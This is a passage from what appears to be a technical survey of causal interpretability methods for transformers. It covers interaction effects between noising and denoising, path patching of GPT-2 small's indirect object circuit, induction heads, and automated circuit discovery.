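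The natural direct and indirect effects of the heads roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is so nonlinear. They showed that the two must add up to the total if there is no interaction, meaning that a head's indirect effect is the same whether the rest of the model processes "she" or "he". They then plotted these two versions of the indirect effect against each other for every head and sentence. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 but explained only 78% of the variance, so the assumption held well on average but less well for individual heads on individual sentences.

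The choice of prompts probably helped. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that changing one pronoun moves the activations too little for much interaction. But when they ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the two indirect effects on a gender-bias task from the 2020 work, the rank correlation was only 0.60. The two findings are compatible because a rank correlation gives the many heads with tiny effects as much weight as the few with large ones.

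### Two effects with one name

Denoising and noising measure different indirect effects, but papers have called both the "natural indirect effect". If the corrupted prompt is the reference x* and the clean prompt is the new input x, the output gained by denoising is the pure indirect effect, and the output lost by noising is the total indirect effect.

| Effect of changing corrupted to clean | How to measure it | Who calls it the natural indirect effect |
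|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect effect | Denoising | Pearl; Vig and colleagues |
| Total indirect effect | Noising | Ban and colleagues (2022); Vaidyanathan and colleagues |

In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied whether models distinguish predicates like "laughed", which apply to each person in a group, from ones like "pushed a rock", which people can do together. They deliberately changed the definition of the indirect effect so that the direct and indirect effects would always add up to the total effect. Pairing the total indirect effect with the pure direct effect guarantees this, even when components interact strongly, because the total indirect effect includes the whole interaction.

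Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the same name because noising is the more common experiment. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) keep the name and explain in a footnote that their "pure indirect effect" is Pearl's natural indirect effect. The survey by Mueller and colleagues cites Pearl but defines an "indirect effect" as the difference between a normal run and one with the mediator changed. If the normal run uses the clean prompt, this difference is the total indirect effect.

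Whether an indirect effect is pure or total also depends on the direction of the change. Vig and colleagues measured the pure indirect effect of changing "nurse" to "man". The nurse sentence produces the stereotype, so a researcher could equally call it the clean prompt and describe the same run as noising. When we measure effects as differences, the pure indirect effect of a change is minus the total indirect effect of the reverse change. We therefore have to check which prompt the unpatched components received and which prompt was the reference to know which effect a paper reports.

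In the invented example used earlier for activation patching, denoising a head raised the logit difference by 2.4 and noising it lowered the difference by 1.2, so the interaction term is −1.2. A negative interaction means the head contributes less when the rest of the network is in its clean state, as we would expect if other components can perform part of its function.

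## When a component's effect depends on the rest of the network

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that an interaction like the invented head's can arise for any component of a transformer. They measured it in GPT-2 small, where it makes up almost the whole noising result for some heads and cancels most of a large effect for others.

### Four runs of the network

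Two prompts and one component allow four different runs. Let Y(1, 0) be the output when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt and the component takes its corrupted value, and likewise for the other three. Then

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0).

The noising effect (the total indirect effect) therefore equals the denoising effect (the pure indirect effect) plus the interaction. Epidemiologists use the same formula, as in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*.

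| Rest of the network | Component | Boulder model: does the hiker live? | Invented head: logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 3 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0 | 1.8 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 1 | −0.6 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 1 | −3 |

In the boulder model, the component is ducking and the "clean" state is the one where the boulder falls. Ducking has an effect of 1 under noising and 0 under denoising, so the interaction is again 1. The four runs of the invented head likewise give an interaction of −1.2.

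### Why any component can interact

A component adds its output h to r, the part of the residual stream that bypasses it. For an attention head, r is the incoming residual stream plus the outputs of the other heads in its layer. For an MLP, r is the stream that the MLP reads. Patching changes h but leaves r unchanged, so the later layers receive a different sum in each of the four runs.

If the later layers were linear, the interaction would be zero. Suppose instead that they square the stream. Let h be 1 and r be 3 in the clean run, and let both be 0 in the corrupted run. The four outputs are 16, 9, 1 and 0, so noising gives 16 − 9 = 7, denoising gives 1 − 0 = 1, and the interaction is 7 − 1 = 6. If we halve both clean values, the interaction falls to a quarter of that, 1.5.

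Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in what bypasses it. Then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four streams. The size of the interaction is therefore at most the length of δ_M, times the length of δ_B, times the greatest curvature in that region. In the squaring example, the second derivative is 2, and 1 × 2 × 3 = 6.

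The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass does not change between the prompts. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes on the later layers' output add. A complete bottleneck meets the first condition because nothing goes around it. For example, patching the residual stream at every token position gives the same result in both directions. The results can differ for a single head, because the skip connection carries information past it.

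The bound allows distant prompts to produce small interactions, but in GPT-2 small the interaction grew with distance. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched activation of six heads step by step from its clean to its corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly linearly. The formula predicts this if the curvature stays about the same, since only δ_M was changing.

### How often the two effects disagree

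To see whether the interaction affects conclusions, they ranked every attention head by its average noising effect and by its average denoising effect. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural or back. For indirect objects, it was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it replaced all the names with unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.513 on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the corruption changed "32" to "01".

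The correlations were even lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. Some of this drop may come from heads that hardly matter, since larger models have more of them and small errors can change their ranking. But the disagreement in GPT-2 small also affects the most important heads.

The problem is largely absent from benchmarks built from compiled programs. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance and can check whether a method finds it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

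Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched component's output with something else that differs between the prompts, such as when it compares two counts. A method that ignores interactions can therefore score well on compiled models and still fail on trained ones.

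### What the interaction does to the indirect object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. The table lists the effects, in logit difference, for example heads from each part of the circuit.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
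|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
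| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the model, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Corrupting head 9.6 raises the logit difference, so a researcher who relied on noising would count 9.6, one of the three name movers, among the most harmful heads.

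The early heads show the opposite pattern. Noising places all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, the size of the published circuit. Denoising places only one of them there, 5.5. The corrupted prompt uses unrelated names and repeats none of them, so a restored signal about repetition has no repeated name to act on. The later heads also have neither "Mary" nor "John" to copy, which probably explains why steering their attention hardly affects the difference between those two logits.

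These are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect. So the ranking describes the task as a whole and may not hold for a particular sentence.

### Patching several components together

Researchers usually use scores for single components to choose a set, which they then ablate together. For two components A and B,

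joint noising effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction.

The cross-interaction is how much the effect of either component changes once the other has been ablated. If A and B feed an AND gate, noising either one alone lowers the output by 1 and noising both also lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. If they feed an OR gate, noising either one alone doesn't change the output and noising both lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1.

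The interaction between one input and the rest of the network has the opposite signs, +1 for an AND gate and −1 for an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. For an ADDER gate, both kinds of interaction are zero, and noising and denoising each find all the inputs.

With more than two components, every subset of two or more can have its own cross-interaction. Three components have four such terms, ten have 1,013, and the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million. Measuring only the pairs is not always enough. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) describes three features that provide information only when all three are present. One family of pairwise scores gives each pair zero, and another gives a value half the size of the true three-way effect.

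We can avoid listing all the terms by treating whole groups as single units. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the 26 heads in the circuit and the 118 outside it:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating everything does less damage than ablating the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. While the circuit is intact, the outside heads push the output toward the right answer, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. After the circuit is ablated, they push it toward the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52. A faithfulness test would measure the 1.44 drop but would not reveal that the outside heads' effect reverses.

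Measuring components in pairs can show which ones depend on one another. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head (duplicate token, induction or previous token) had negative cross-interactions. This fits a chain, in which an early head loses part of its effect when a head that relays its signal is missing. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive cross-interactions. For example, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halved the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, changing its effect from −1.25 to −0.62.

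The early heads and the negative name movers all have positive interactions with the network as a whole, so we can't tell from that number alone whether a head has a helpful effect that depends on other heads or a harmful one. Heimersheim and Nanda's AND gates describe only the helpful case.

Ablating components in pairs can also reveal unexpected redundancy. In the year task, earlier work described the first few MLP layers of GPT-2 small mainly as a chain, in which most layers rely on the ones before them. In a pure chain, every cross-interaction would be negative. But ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that the two layers partly do the same job. MLP 2 also overlapped with MLP 3. The result held whether Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced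 the activations with averages or with values from individual corrupted prompts.

### Which backups respond

Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backup name movers because their direct effects passed a 2% threshold, which the paper called arbitrary, after the name movers had been removed. The usual account of self-repair treats backups as idle copies that take over when the name movers are gone, but only four of the eight behave like name movers. All four have a negative interaction with the rest of the network, as we would expect of redundant components. Their noising effects should therefore grow when the name movers are ablated, but for three of the four they don't.

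| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Noising effect | Change when the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and writes against it | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | Attends to both names and copies both | 0.045 | +0.066 |
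| 10.2 | Attends to both names and copies both | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and raises its logit | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Head 9.0 could not have changed its output in response, because no name mover comes before it. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 could have responded to two of the three name movers. They seem to be weaker name movers that work alongside the main ones, and their negative interactions must come from other parts of the network.

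The changes for all eight backup heads add up to 1.06, and heads 10.2 and 11.2 account for 0.86 of this. Head 11.2 works against the right answer in the intact model and begins to help when the name movers are ablated. The largest change is in head 10.7, a negative name mover outside the backup group, whose effect went from −1.25 to +0.27. This change of about 1.5 is larger than those of the eight backups combined.

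*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) reached a similar result by a different method. Erramilli intervened on many combinations of components, fitted a model in which their effects add up, and tested whether including cross-interactions improved its predictions for new combinations. Of the interactions between three pairs of head groups in this circuit, the one between the name movers and negative name movers improved predictions most, ahead of the one between the name movers and their backups.

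Repair in this circuit therefore depends at least as much on opposing heads changing their behaviour as on backup heads becoming active. This favours the counterweight account, although ablating the name movers completely can't show whether the response is gradual. The result doesn't contradict Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' direct contribution rose as a group. Some individual backups do respond, including 10.6, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21. Gong and colleagues also set the name movers to zero instead of giving them values from another prompt, and direct contributions leave out any effect that passes through later heads.

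### Removing the interaction or reporting it

To score the component alone, a researcher could use denoising, which leaves out the interaction. In the indirect object circuit, denoising still ranks the name movers at the top but misses nearly all of the early heads. Noising keeps the early heads but ranks the name movers, and the backups that resemble them, lower.

Choosing more similar prompts shrinks the interaction and brings the noising and denoising rankings closer together, but they may agree on the wrong heads. When the corruption only swapped the names, noising ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which it had ranked second when the corruption used unrelated names. Close agreement between noising and denoising is therefore not evidence that a search has found the early causes.

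Another option is to stop the rest of the network from responding. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch sets of heads while holding some later components at their original values, and average the results over many choices of what to hold. When they patched each group alone and let everything later respond, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. With later components held fixed, the backups scored 0.60 and the name movers 1.16.

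This corrected the order of the two groups, but the practical gain was small. Across 15 combinations of model and task, removing the heads ranked highest by a search based on the method gave an average damage score of 0.65, compared with 0.64 for heads ranked by ordinary noising. Holding all eligible later components fixed made the results worse in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a result in its own right. They draw on *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015), in which Ikram and VanderWeele object to treating it as a statistical nuisance. One of their examples is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and in each group one male turns into a female. The males are the cause, the female is the mediator, and the offspring are the outcome. Neither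 males alone nor a female alone can produce offspring, so the direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero. The whole effect is interaction, but an explanation that left out the female would be incomplete. The induction heads in GPT-2 small have a similar role, since their signal matters only when later heads can use it.

Reporting the interaction for every head roughly doubles the number of runs in a noising experiment. For 144 heads, each pair of prompts needs 288 patched runs instead of 144, plus the two unpatched ones. A large value is a sign that the head's effect depends on the prompt or on other components, but finding out which ones requires further ablations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the values in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, and they expect interactions to be harder to interpret where many components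 share several functions.

Cross-interactions are not always worth measuring. In Erramilli's study of refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, adding up the separate effects explained 98.3% of the variance on new interventions, and including pairs brought no detectable improvement. Testing these sums on new combinations can show whether a search for interactions is needed.

For early causes, noising against unrelated names is the better of the two directions, as long as the researcher reads the score as conditional on the state of the rest of the network. Head 5.5's noising effect of 1.082 shows that the head matters when the rest of the network is in its clean state. With S-inhibition head 8.6 ablated, the effect falls by 0.503, to about 0.58. Because 8.6's output is then fixed, the remaining effect must reach the logits by other routes, but these numbers aren't enough to identify those routes.

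## Path patching, which follows one route backwards

Path patching tests which routes carry a component's effect by sending its corrupted value to one later component while everything else still receives the clean value. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace the indirect object circuit. In each test, the sender is an attention head, and the receiver is either the final residual stream or an input to a later head.

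A head has three such inputs. It computes a query at its own position and a key at every position it can attend to, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. It then copies the values from those positions. A sender can therefore act through the query or keys to change where a later head attends, or through the values to change what that head copies.

### The procedure

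1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the same outputs and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again with the sender's output set to its corrupted value. Hold every other head at its clean output, but let the MLPs and layer normalisation compute as usual.
4. Record the value that the receiver takes in this run. The heads after it are still frozen, so they don't respond yet.
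5. Run the model on the clean prompt once more, with the sender back at its clean value. Give the receiver the value from step 4, let everything after it respond, and record the logit difference.

The route's effect is the fall in the logit difference from step 2 to step 5. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts, and the corrupted prompt in each pair used three unrelated names.

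Suppose a sender s affects a receiver r and the output y, with r = 2s and y = 3r − 2s. The value of s is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

| Where the corrupted value of s goes | r | s as y receives it | y | Fall in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (clean run) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| To r only | 0 | 1 | −2 | 6 |
| To y only | 2 | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| To both (activation patching) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

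Activation patching gives only the net effect, an increase of 4 in the output. Path patching shows that the route through r raises the output by 6 and the direct route lowers it by 2. In the second row, y receives s from the clean run and a value of r computed from the corrupted run. This mixture defines a path-specific effect, with the clean prompt as the reference.

### Tracing the indirect object circuit

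Wang and colleagues traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", working backwards from the logits. They first took the final residual stream as the receiver and tried every head at the last word as the sender. Corrupting the routes from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and corrupting those from 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it. Unlike direct logit attribution, this test also measures the effects a head's output has through later MLPs.

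The three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues therefore called these three heads name movers. They called the two harmful heads negative name movers because those heads passed the same test with the sign of their output reversed.

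The next receivers were the name movers' queries, because the name movers' values seemed only to copy names and the key at "Mary" comes too early in the sentence to contain much about who the giver is. Four heads, called the S-inhibition heads, caused a significant drop through this route: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four routes at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

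The S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". They could be passing on the name itself or the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the names, the positions or both had changed. This was ordinary activation patching, and it gave the following logit differences:

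| Name information | Original position information | Swapped position information |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The logit difference is close to 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 for the original position information and −1 for swapped, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for original, unrelated or swapped names. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Patching in outputs from sentences with a longer opening left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57, so the signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than an absolute position in the sentence.

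The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", not the first, so an earlier head must have brought the first one's position there. Wang and colleagues used the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers and found four senders. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, the duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after the first "John", as induction heads do.

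Patching the keys instead of the values also identified heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention is more diffuse. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 had opposite effects through the keys and the values. Activation patching would have combined these two effects into one number.

To test whether these early heads are the source of the position signal, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences with altered positions. The logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as it did when the S-inhibition heads were altered directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of the drop from altering the S-inhibition heads.

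The last receivers were the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John". Two heads, 2.2 and 4.11, had sizeable effects, and both attend mainly to the previous token. They also had the highest scores for this on random sequences of tokens, which have no names or grammar. On the same sequences, heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three strongest duplicate token heads. This is good evidence that the labels also describe what the heads do outside the task.

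The trace has gaps. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and they had to repeat the first search to find the backup heads. They did not work out how the induction heads produce a position signal. They also treated MLPs as part of the paths between heads. Ablating most MLP layers one at a time did little damage, but ablating all the layers after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the MLPs must contribute to the task in ways the circuit diagram leaves out.

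### Automating the trace

Each new receiver requires another test of every earlier head. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) automates the process by turning any head with an unusually large effect into a receiver for the next round. It sets a stricter threshold for senders in early layers, which reduces false positives but makes the search more likely to miss causes several layers back.

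To save time, the researchers first discard heads that seem unimportant. One of their two criteria combines the size of a head's weights with how much its activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. The filtering removed 56% of heads on average and shortened the search by 60% to 93% in models with up to seven billion parameters.

The faster search also missed heads. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, full path patching selected 21 heads that restored 97% of the logit difference. The faster search selected 19 heads, including 18 of those 21, and they restored 82%. On average across four models, it found 52% to 78% of the heads that the full search selected, depending on the task.

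### Hypotheses as sets of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from one sender and receiver to any set of paths. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter for a behaviour. To test it, we send the clean prompt along those paths and a corrupted prompt along all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change.

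To control the paths separately, they rewrite the network as a tree in which every path starts from its own copy of the input, although paths can still share later components. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and skip connections around both:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path. In the tree, these become four separate inputs:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

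When all four copies are equal, the output is unchanged. To test whether f₁ ignores what f₀ writes, we set x₃ to the corrupted input and leave the other three clean. For example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. With x₃ = 0, it is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so f₁ does not ignore what f₀ writes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the patched output is exactly the one in Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect.

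All the paths outside the hypothesis receive the same corrupted prompt. This lets the program reuse intermediate results, but it also means the method treats paths that cancel each other as unimportant. If f₀(x) = −x, corrupting either the direct path or the path through f₀ changes the output, but corrupting both together changes nothing. For the same reason, a hypothesis that left out both of the boulder's routes to the hiker's survival would pass. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this because their hypotheses cover only the inputs they test, and they warn that the paths may stop cancelling on other inputs.

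### What induction heads read

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to check a standard account of induction heads. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan" because "athan" followed "N" earlier. In this account, a previous token head marks "athan" as the token that came after "N". When "N" appears again, the induction head attends to a token with that mark and copies it.

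They studied a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, which had one clear previous token head (0.0) and two induction heads (1.5 and 1.6). They measured how closely each hypothesis reproduced the model's loss, token by token, on 100,000 passages of web text. A score of 100% means the losses match exactly, and 0% means the hypothesis does no better than the hypothesis that the induction heads don't matter.

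| Paths into the induction heads that the hypothesis includes | Score |
|---|---|
| Keys from head 0.0; queries and values directly from the current and copied tokens | 28.2% |
| Also what any first-layer head computes from those single tokens | 48.6% |
| Also information from the last three tokens in keys and queries | 55.2% |
| Also the copied token itself, in the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

So the standard account poorly describes what these two heads do on ordinary text, even though the mechanism exists. The third row suggests that they match short phrases as well as single tokens.

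The last row came from examining the third hypothesis's errors, which were often on names such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the passage. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning it predicts that a token that has appeared is more likely to appear again, whatever came before it. Parroting requires information about which token the head is attending to, and the third hypothesis had removed that information from the head's keys. The third hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps and 46% on uncommon tokens that had appeared before, as parroting would predict.

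Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested which heads of GPT-2 small use the number in prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-". A hypothesis with two important heads scored 72.8%, and one with eight of the 144 scored 98.0%. A high score means that the listed paths are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but the list may still be incomplete. In their example, identical components determine the output by majority vote, so a hypothesis that lists any majority of them scores 100%, even though the others vote too. The remaining 136 heads may therefore also have used the number.

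### What the measured route includes

A sender–receiver test specifies only the part of a route between the sender and the receiver. The sender's corrupted value reflects every path from the prompt to the sender, and after step 5 the receiver's new value can affect the logits through any path. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' values, for example, the effect could reach the logits through the name movers, the negative name movers or both.

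Path patching can also give different results for the same pair of heads depending on which components we freeze. Wang and colleagues let MLPs respond, so a signal that passes through an MLP on its way to the receiver still counts as direct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines path patching more narrowly, as replacing the activation along a single connection, so a path through an MLP between the two heads counts as a separate route.

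The value at which we freeze the other components also matters. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a network that computes a + b − ab, where each input has a direct path to the output and a path through the product. Both inputs are originally 1, which gives an output of 1, and the corrupted value of each input is 0.

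| Path | Effect of corrupting only this path | Effect of restoring only this path | Average over all settings of the other paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → product → output | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| b → product → output | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| b → output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The first column shows path patching with everything else clean, as Wang and colleagues ran it. It counts the product twice, because corrupting either input removes it. The second column leaves the product out, because the product stays at 0 until we restore both inputs. Only the average, the Shapley value, adds up to the output, and computing it exactly for k paths requires 2ᵏ⁻¹ settings per path.

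Freezing the other heads at clean values was probably the right choice for tracing early causes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the duplicate token and previous token heads have almost no effect when the rest of the network is corrupted, so a trace that started from the corrupted prompt might never have revealed them.

### Why two successive routes need not combine

Suppose head B writes two numbers to the residual stream. The first comes from an earlier head A, and the second comes from elsewhere. A later head M reads the first number, another later head N reads the second, and the output is M + N. Every value these heads write is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching A → B lowers the output by 1, and so does patching B → N. But patching the full route A → B → N changes nothing, because N reads only the second number, which doesn't depend on A.

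The indirect object trace has the same form. One experiment shows that the duplicate token and induction heads affect the logits through the S-inhibition heads, and another shows that the S-inhibition heads affect the logits through the name movers' queries. Neither shows that the same information travels the whole route. The position experiment is better evidence for this, since altering the position signal in the early heads had nearly the same effect as altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Mueller's exception for bottlenecks would also support it, but only if all the relevant information had to pass through the S-inhibition heads.

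In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) look for whole paths. For each text, they remove connections from GPT-2 small until removing another would change the model's top prediction. They then keep the paths that remain for many texts requiring a skill, such as induction, but not for altered versions of those texts.

When Chen and colleagues removed the paths for one skill, the model kept its original prediction in at most 8% of texts, even when the texts were chosen for other skills. The paths matter, but the test doesn't show that each set is specific to one skill. Chen and colleagues argue that complex skills build on simpler ones, which would explain some of the overlap.

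Testing every path is impossible in all but the smallest networks. Liu and colleagues count about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in an image classifier with 12 layers of 128 neurons. Following only the strongest links doesn't reliably find the strongest paths. In a three-layer network, a search that kept the strongest connections at each layer had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested before it included all the strongest ones, and a search that kept the strongest neurons had to list about 10,000 times as many. A backward trace that keeps only the senders with large effects may also miss some of the strongest paths.

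### Removing one complete path

*IPE* (Isolating Path Effects; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines a test of single paths with a backward search. The test removes one path between the input and the logits and leaves every other path intact, including those that share components with it.

The method works out how each component's output would change if only the message from the previous component on the path changed. If component c normally receives a total input x_c and computes f_c, then

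change in c's output = f_c(x_c + change in the previous output) − f_c(x_c).

Suppose we want to remove the path a → b → c → logits. In the original run, a writes 1 to the stream, b receives a total of 3 and doubles it to 6, and c receives a total of 10 and computes ReLU(10 − 5) = 5. We first subtract a's output from b's input, so b would write 4 instead of 6. We pass this change of −2 only to c, which would then receive 8 and write 3 instead of 5. Finally, we subtract 2 from the last residual stream and compute the logits. All other components still receive the original 1 from a and 6 from b.

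In a second version, the path carries, rather than nothing, what it would have carried on a corrupted prompt. This gives the same result as corrupting one copy of the input in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tree. It therefore measures the path's effect when every other path is clean, and the effects of different paths still need not add up to their combined effect.

The search begins at the logits and extends each path backwards by one component at a time. It scores each partial path as if the path were complete and drops any that score below a threshold. Brunello and colleagues assume that no complete path contributes more than the partial path it extends. They also expect long paths to have little influence, so most branches should end early. Lowering the threshold finds more paths but takes more computation.

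With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its connections. These figures exclude anything the search added to the circuit. Brunello and colleagues also entered both versions in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. Each cell below gives the performance ratio (higher is better), then the distance from the full model (lower is better).

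| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Patching single connections | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| IPE, corrupted input | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

On GPT-2 small, the version with corrupted inputs did about as well as patching single connections. This version had an advantage over plain removal because the benchmark also uses corrupted prompts to score circuits. On Qwen-2.5, both versions were only moderately better than chance. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few connections, because a deeper model has far more paths, many of which reuse the same connections.

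The benchmark is a poor test of what is new about the method because it has no format for whole paths. Brunello and colleagues therefore scored each connection by adding up the scores of all the paths that used it, which discards the information about whole paths.

The rule for dropping partial paths may also cause some of the losses. A partial path's score combines all the ways of extending it back to the input. If one extension raises the logit difference by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the partial path can score close to zero, and the search drops both extensions. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of cancellation is common in small image classifiers. They compared the total size of the positive and negative parts of a neuron's effect with its net effect, and the ratio was about three times as high for paths as for single connections. Nobody has measured how many paths IPE loses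 to cancellation in a language model.

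## Gradient estimates and automatic search for circuits

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component or connection tested. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate, and 179,749 in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Researchers can automate the search, which saves them time but not much computation, or they can use gradients to estimate the results of all the patches at once.

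### Pruning from the output backwards

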